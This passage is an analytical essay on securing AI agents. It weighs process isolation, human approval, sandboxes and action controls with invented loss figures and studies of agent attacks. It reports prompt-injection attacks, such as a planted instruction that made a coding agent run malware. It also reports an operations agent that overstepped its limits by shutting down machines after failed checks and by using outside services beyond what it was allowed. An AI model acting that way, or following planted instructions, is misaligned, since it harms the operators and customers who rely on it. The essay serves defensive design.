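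A small calculation with invented numbers shows how approval and isolation combine. Suppose misuse of the ticket token causes 1 unit of damage to the company, misuse of the database password 20, misuse of the email key 10 and misuse of the deployment key 100. Each handler has an independent 2% chance per year that an attacker takes over its code and misuses every credential within reach.

In the shared service, an attacker who takes over any handler reaches all four credentials, which together are worth 131 units. The expected yearly loss is

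(1 − 0.98^4) × 131 = 10.17.

If each handler has its own process and gives no onward access to the others, each takeover exposes one credential. The expected loss is then

0.02 × (1 + 20 + 10 + 100) = 2.62.

If there is also a 10% chance per year that a mistake or a planted instruction leads the model to request a harmful deployment, the expected loss rises by 0.10 × 100 = 10 units. Isolation doesn't reduce this added loss, because the deployment worker carries out any request that passes the checks. If an engineer has to approve each deployment and catches 70% of the harmful ones, the added loss falls to 3 units.

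| Controls | Loss from compromised handlers | Loss from a misled model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.17 | 10.00 | 20.17 |
| Approval alone | 10.17 | 3.00 | 13.17 |
| Isolation alone | 2.62 | 10.00 | 12.62 |
| Both | 2.62 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

Isolation saves 7.55 units and approval saves 7. The savings add up because each control reduces a different loss, so the company does much better with both than with either alone. An outer sandbox would not change these figures because it has to let the agent use all four credentials.

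### Assumptions that reverse the order

Isolation alone beats approval alone by only 0.55 units. Let p be each handler's yearly chance of compromise, m the chance that the model requests a harmful deployment, and c the share of those requests that approval catches. Approval alone is better when

100·m·c > 131·[1 − (1 − p)^4 − p].

The left side is what approval saves, and the right side is what isolation saves. If the other values stay the same, these changes are enough to reverse the order:

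| Assumption | Value in the example | Approval alone is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful deployments that approval catches | 70% | above 75.5% |
| Yearly chance of a harmful deployment request | 10% | above 10.8% |
| Yearly chance of compromise, per handler | 2% | below about 1.85% |
| Chance that the isolation is useless that year | 0% | above about 7.3% |

Measured catch rates for reviewers fall on both sides of 75.5%. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate approval alone would leave a total loss of 18.81. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 75.8% of unsafe requests when shown the most informative prompt, which would lower the total loss to 12.59, just below that of isolation alone. Neither group was responsible for real production servers, so a company would have to test its own engineers with planted, harmless requests.

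There is even less evidence about how likely a harmful request is. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. This suggests that attackers are trying more often, but it doesn't show how often they succeed against an agent with a deployment key. According to the same article, the best-known cases are still research demonstrations.

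The assumption of independence favors isolation. Suppose instead that all four handlers use the same flawed library, and an attacker who can take over one can always take over the rest. The chance of a takeover is then 2% in total, and the attacker gets all four credentials with or without separate processes. Isolation therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged at 2.62.

The loss also depends on what an attacker can reach after taking over the ticket worker. If the attacker can always write a reply that makes the model request a harmful deployment, the loss with isolation alone rises by 0.02 × 100 = 2 units to 14.62, which is worse than approval alone. With both controls, the loss rises only from 5.62 to 6.22, because approval also catches 70% of these requests.

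An isolated worker can also escape. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which proposes a way to classify and measure sandboxes, lists unknown kernel flaws and misconfiguration among the risks that remain after a company isolates its software. For a small company, misconfiguration may well be the more likely risk, such as giving all four workers the same cloud account.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the controls. On these numbers, a company that doesn't use capability approval shouldn't spend more than 7.55 units a year on isolation. Adding approval doesn't lower that limit, because the engineer never sees what an attacker does with a stolen key.

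### The case for containment first

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic's engineers have therefore focused mostly on limiting the agent's environment, because those limits don't depend on the model's output.

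Anthropic's figures for prompt injection show why it doesn't rely on the model alone. In one test, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5% to 6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them. An attacker who can open a hundred tickets is in a similar position. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody wrote down.

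NVIDIA bases its argument on where a check runs. An executor cannot track a command after the command starts another program, but a sandbox enforced by the operating system covers every program inside it. NVIDIA therefore expects such a sandbox to make lists of blocked commands redundant, though it would keep them as a fallback in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

Willison (2026) reaches a similar view in *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*. The security company PromptArmor had reported an attack on a coding agent made by the data company Snowflake, which has since fixed the flaw. When a user asked the agent to review a code repository that contained a planted instruction, the agent ran a command that downloaded and executed the attacker's program. It didn't ask for approval because its allowlist treated the program at the start of the command as safe. Willison says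 he doesn't trust such lists and would rather treat an agent's commands "as if they could do anything that process itself is allowed to do".

The evidence supports this position well for shell commands. In both Li's tests of eight coding agents and Roy's account of protected source files, checks on command text missed effects that a limit on the process could catch. A sandbox also works against a harmful user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, where the user had already agreed to the task.

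The argument is weaker for an agent with four fixed tools and no shell. Willison's criticism concerns patterns that match commands, so it doesn't apply to an email tool with a separate recipient field, which the executor can compare with the contacts on a ticket. An outer boundary could make that comparison only by parsing requests to the mail provider, which would make it another check on actions.

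Containment also doesn't prevent most model errors inside the boundary. NVIDIA's guidance says that it doesn't address inaccurate or manipulated output from AI tools, which it treats as the user's responsibility. A developer may review a coding agent's code before using it, but the operations agent's output can be a live deployment that may get no later review. Anthropic also recommends limits on tools, and says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change production data.

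### The case for controls on actions

Microsoft reports four incidents involving its Azure SRE Agent, none of which involved an attacker. In the one that best supports controls on actions, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe and shut the machine down anyway. Microsoft describes this as a case in which the agent had the authority to act but took the wrong action.

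Neither a sandbox nor separate processes would have prevented the shutdown, because the agent was supposed to be able to shut down machines. An allowlist of operations and targets would probably have admitted the request too. The missing information was whether all five checks had passed. The executor could have required that evidence before accepting the request, or a person could have asked for it. Microsoft had an approval policy, but it didn't cover the path the agent's request took.

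For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. These rules require the same approval for restarting a spare test machine as for restarting a critical one. The company is therefore building a separate guard that scores what an action does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is recent and confirmed. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would need a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and gives no error rates.

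The other three incidents are weaker evidence for action controls. In one, the agent's GitHub token expired, so it worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. In another, it had no tool for reading images and uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service. Microsoft fixed both problems by containment. It moved the code the model writes into a microVM for each agent, put the program that controls the agent outside the microVM, and blocked network access by default.

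In the remaining incident, the agent found a customer's password in a code repository. It quoted the password in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The agent had permission to read the repository, so a file boundary would have allowed the read, and most companies wouldn't require approval for reading. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

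Microsoft already uses a sandbox and argues that the remaining harm comes from agents using authority they validly hold, so its position is not a case against sandboxes. The table supports its argument for model errors and for injections that use permitted actions. Four incidents chosen by one company don't show how common each kind of harm is, but the shutdown is a clear example of harm that containment can't prevent.

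Microsoft also ties credentials to actions. Programs in the microVM receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside replaces it with a real credential for only one tool call, one destination and one approved operation. The placeholder then stops working. As with a short-lived token for build 812, compromised code in the operations agent's ticket handler would find no permanent deployment key to steal, even if all the handlers shared a process. It could still interfere with a deployment in progress, and the proxy would hold enough authority to need strong protection.

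### The case for isolation before permissions

Wu and colleagues call isolation "a necessary precursor" to reliable access control in systems that run apps from different developers. They compare these systems to web browsers, which first relied on rules about which site's code could read which data. When those rules proved inadequate, browser makers added sandboxes and separate processes, including Chrome's Site Isolation feature. A rule that one site must not read another's data is much harder to enforce if a bug gives either site access to the memory they share.

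In Microsoft's GitHub incident, the agent could read the source code of the program meant to control its credentials, because both were on one machine. Microsoft says that a check in the same environment as the agent can inspect its commands, but the agent can change, stop or bypass the check.

Many agents that run on a user's own computer have no such separation. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) explains that every stage of these programs, from reading a request to running a command, has the full privileges of the user who started the program.

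Wu and colleagues' claim holds for the last row of the table, where hostile code can skip both the allowlist and the approval prompt, but it is too strong for the other rows. Progent, for example, sharply reduced successful injections by checking tool calls, without putting the handlers in separate processes. A misled model that can only produce text and fill in fields for fixed tools can't rewrite the executor's policy. Wu and colleagues' design still needs permissions, because isolation doesn't stop attacks within a single app.

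A company has to isolate an agent's checks before refining its permissions if the model, or anyone who can influence it, can get code running alongside those checks. A shell, a code interpreter or a plugin from an unknown author makes this possible. If the agent has only a few fixed handlers, the checks are useful even before they are isolated, and the urgency of isolation depends on how likely a bug in one handler is and what else it would expose.

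### Tests of layered controls

Two preprints measured the effect of adding one layer of control to another. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system in which one part proposes an action, another applies the policy, a third carries out the action and a fourth reviews the records. The 313 test cases included ordinary work, dangerous operations, attempts to disguise them, and misuse of approvals. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly. The rate fell to 30.8% with every layer except the operating-system sandbox, and to 7.7% when the sandbox was added.

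The policy and approval layers lowered the attack success rate by 67.5 percentage points, and the sandbox lowered it by another 23.1. Jing added the sandbox last, so its share counts only attacks that had passed the other layers, and the result doesn't show whether the sandbox or the other layers would do better alone. The complete system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Jing used a model of the sandbox's behavior for the full set of cases. Rerunning 66 attacks on the real sandbox gave almost the same overall success rate, 7.6%, but the results often differed on individual cases.

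Jing also left the decision to three language models, prompting them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. They still allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and one model treated the words "please execute this" as authorization. Approval has the effects shown in the table only when a mechanism outside the model enforces it.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the whole agent, so a careful model offers no protection. A tool allowlist let 66 of 74 attacks succeed. Adding the kind of sandbox that current coding agents put around shell commands reduced this only to 56. Commey's own design let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review.

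In that design, the agent runs in a sandbox that lets it do almost nothing except send requests to a broker. The broker works out which file, program or address a request would affect, and applies the policy to that target instead of to the name in the request. Any program the broker starts runs in another sandbox with rules from the same policy. Each approval covers one exact operation and works only once.

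If a careless reviewer had approved all 14 held requests, as many as 16 attacks might have succeeded, still far fewer than 56. A request that did nothing took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the programs Commey timed took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the protection. Lost work was a bigger drawback than these delays. The agent could finish only 4 of 7 complete workflows, although it managed 43 of 46 single operations. A company that needed the other three workflows would have to loosen the policy, and the test doesn't show how many attacks would then succeed.

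Jing's result is a reason to include a command sandbox, but Commey's is a reason not to rely on it alone. Both researchers tested their own systems, and many of Commey's attacks target the weakness that his design addresses. Neither compared handlers that share a process with handlers that each have their own, so their tests can't show how much isolating actions from one another would add. The clearest measurement of that is still Niu and colleagues' test of malicious plugins, in which the attacks succeeded every time once OpenClaw's gateway had loaded the plugins.

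### When a shared service is defensible

A company can reasonably keep its handlers in one service with an allowlist if it can accept losing everything the service holds, because a fault in any handler can expose all the credentials. Considering only the most likely failure of a single handler would understate the possible loss. In the invented example, that loss is 131 units if the service holds the deployment key and 31 if it doesn't. For the three remaining handlers, the expected loss is 1.82 units a year in a shared service and 0.62 in separate processes. The company might sensibly decide that reducing the expected loss by 1.20 units a year isn't worth maintaining three sets of accounts, message formats and logs.

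The service should also run no code from the model or from strangers, which rules out a shell, a code interpreter and third-party plugins. Its handlers should be few and short enough for the company's engineers to review. Code that opens complicated files from outside should run elsewhere.

The allowlist has to check arguments as well as tool names, refuse the call if a check fails, and apply the rights of the person making the request. Any irreversible action it still allows should require approval from someone who can see its exact target. An outer sandbox is still worthwhile, mainly to protect the machine and limit where stolen data can go.

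An agent that looks up orders and drafts replies for an employee to send meets these conditions, but the full operations agent doesn't, because a customer's attachment and the key to the production servers end up in the same process. An agent stops meeting them when a developer adds a tool with a more valuable credential, so developers should reconsider the decision each time they add a tool.

### Which actions to separate first

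The company should begin wherever material from strangers can reach a valuable credential. McKerchar recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which helps to find these places. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The rule is about whole agents, but a company can also apply it to each process. The operations agent's shared process does all three, since it opens customers' attachments, reads the customer database and deploys software.

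Moving out either the ticket handler or the deployment handler would separate the attachments from the most valuable key. With the invented numbers, the deployment handler should be moved first, because that alone cuts the expected loss from compromised handlers from 10.17 to 3.82, or 84% of what full isolation would save. Moving the database handler next brings the loss to 2.84, and separating the last two brings it to 2.62.

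The order changes if the ticket handler is much more exposed than the others, as it may be if it opens complicated file formats. If its yearly chance of compromise is 10% and each of the others' is 0.5%, the shared service has an expected loss of 14.86. Moving the deployment handler out reduces this to 3.88, while moving the ticket handler out reduces it to 2.04.

If one handler both reads material from strangers and holds a valuable credential, the company has to split it into two processes, as when one process downloads attachments and another opens them.

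A company whose agent has forty tools needs to choose which connections to isolate first. McKerchar advises starting with the three to five most sensitive, such as cloud services, payments and identity management. Each should become a tool with a fixed format in a separate container, where a broker holds the credential and makes the call. The agent then chooses only the tool and its parameters, and can't send the credential to another address. It also can't explore parts of a service that no tool covers, which is a real drawback for an agent that investigates unfamiliar faults.

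Before moving a handler, the company should check whether the agent can produce the same effect another way. Microsoft now checks for this in its reviews, after finding that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel. If the operations agent can also reach the production servers with an old key in a configuration file, running the deployment handler in a new process won't protect them until somebody revokes that key.
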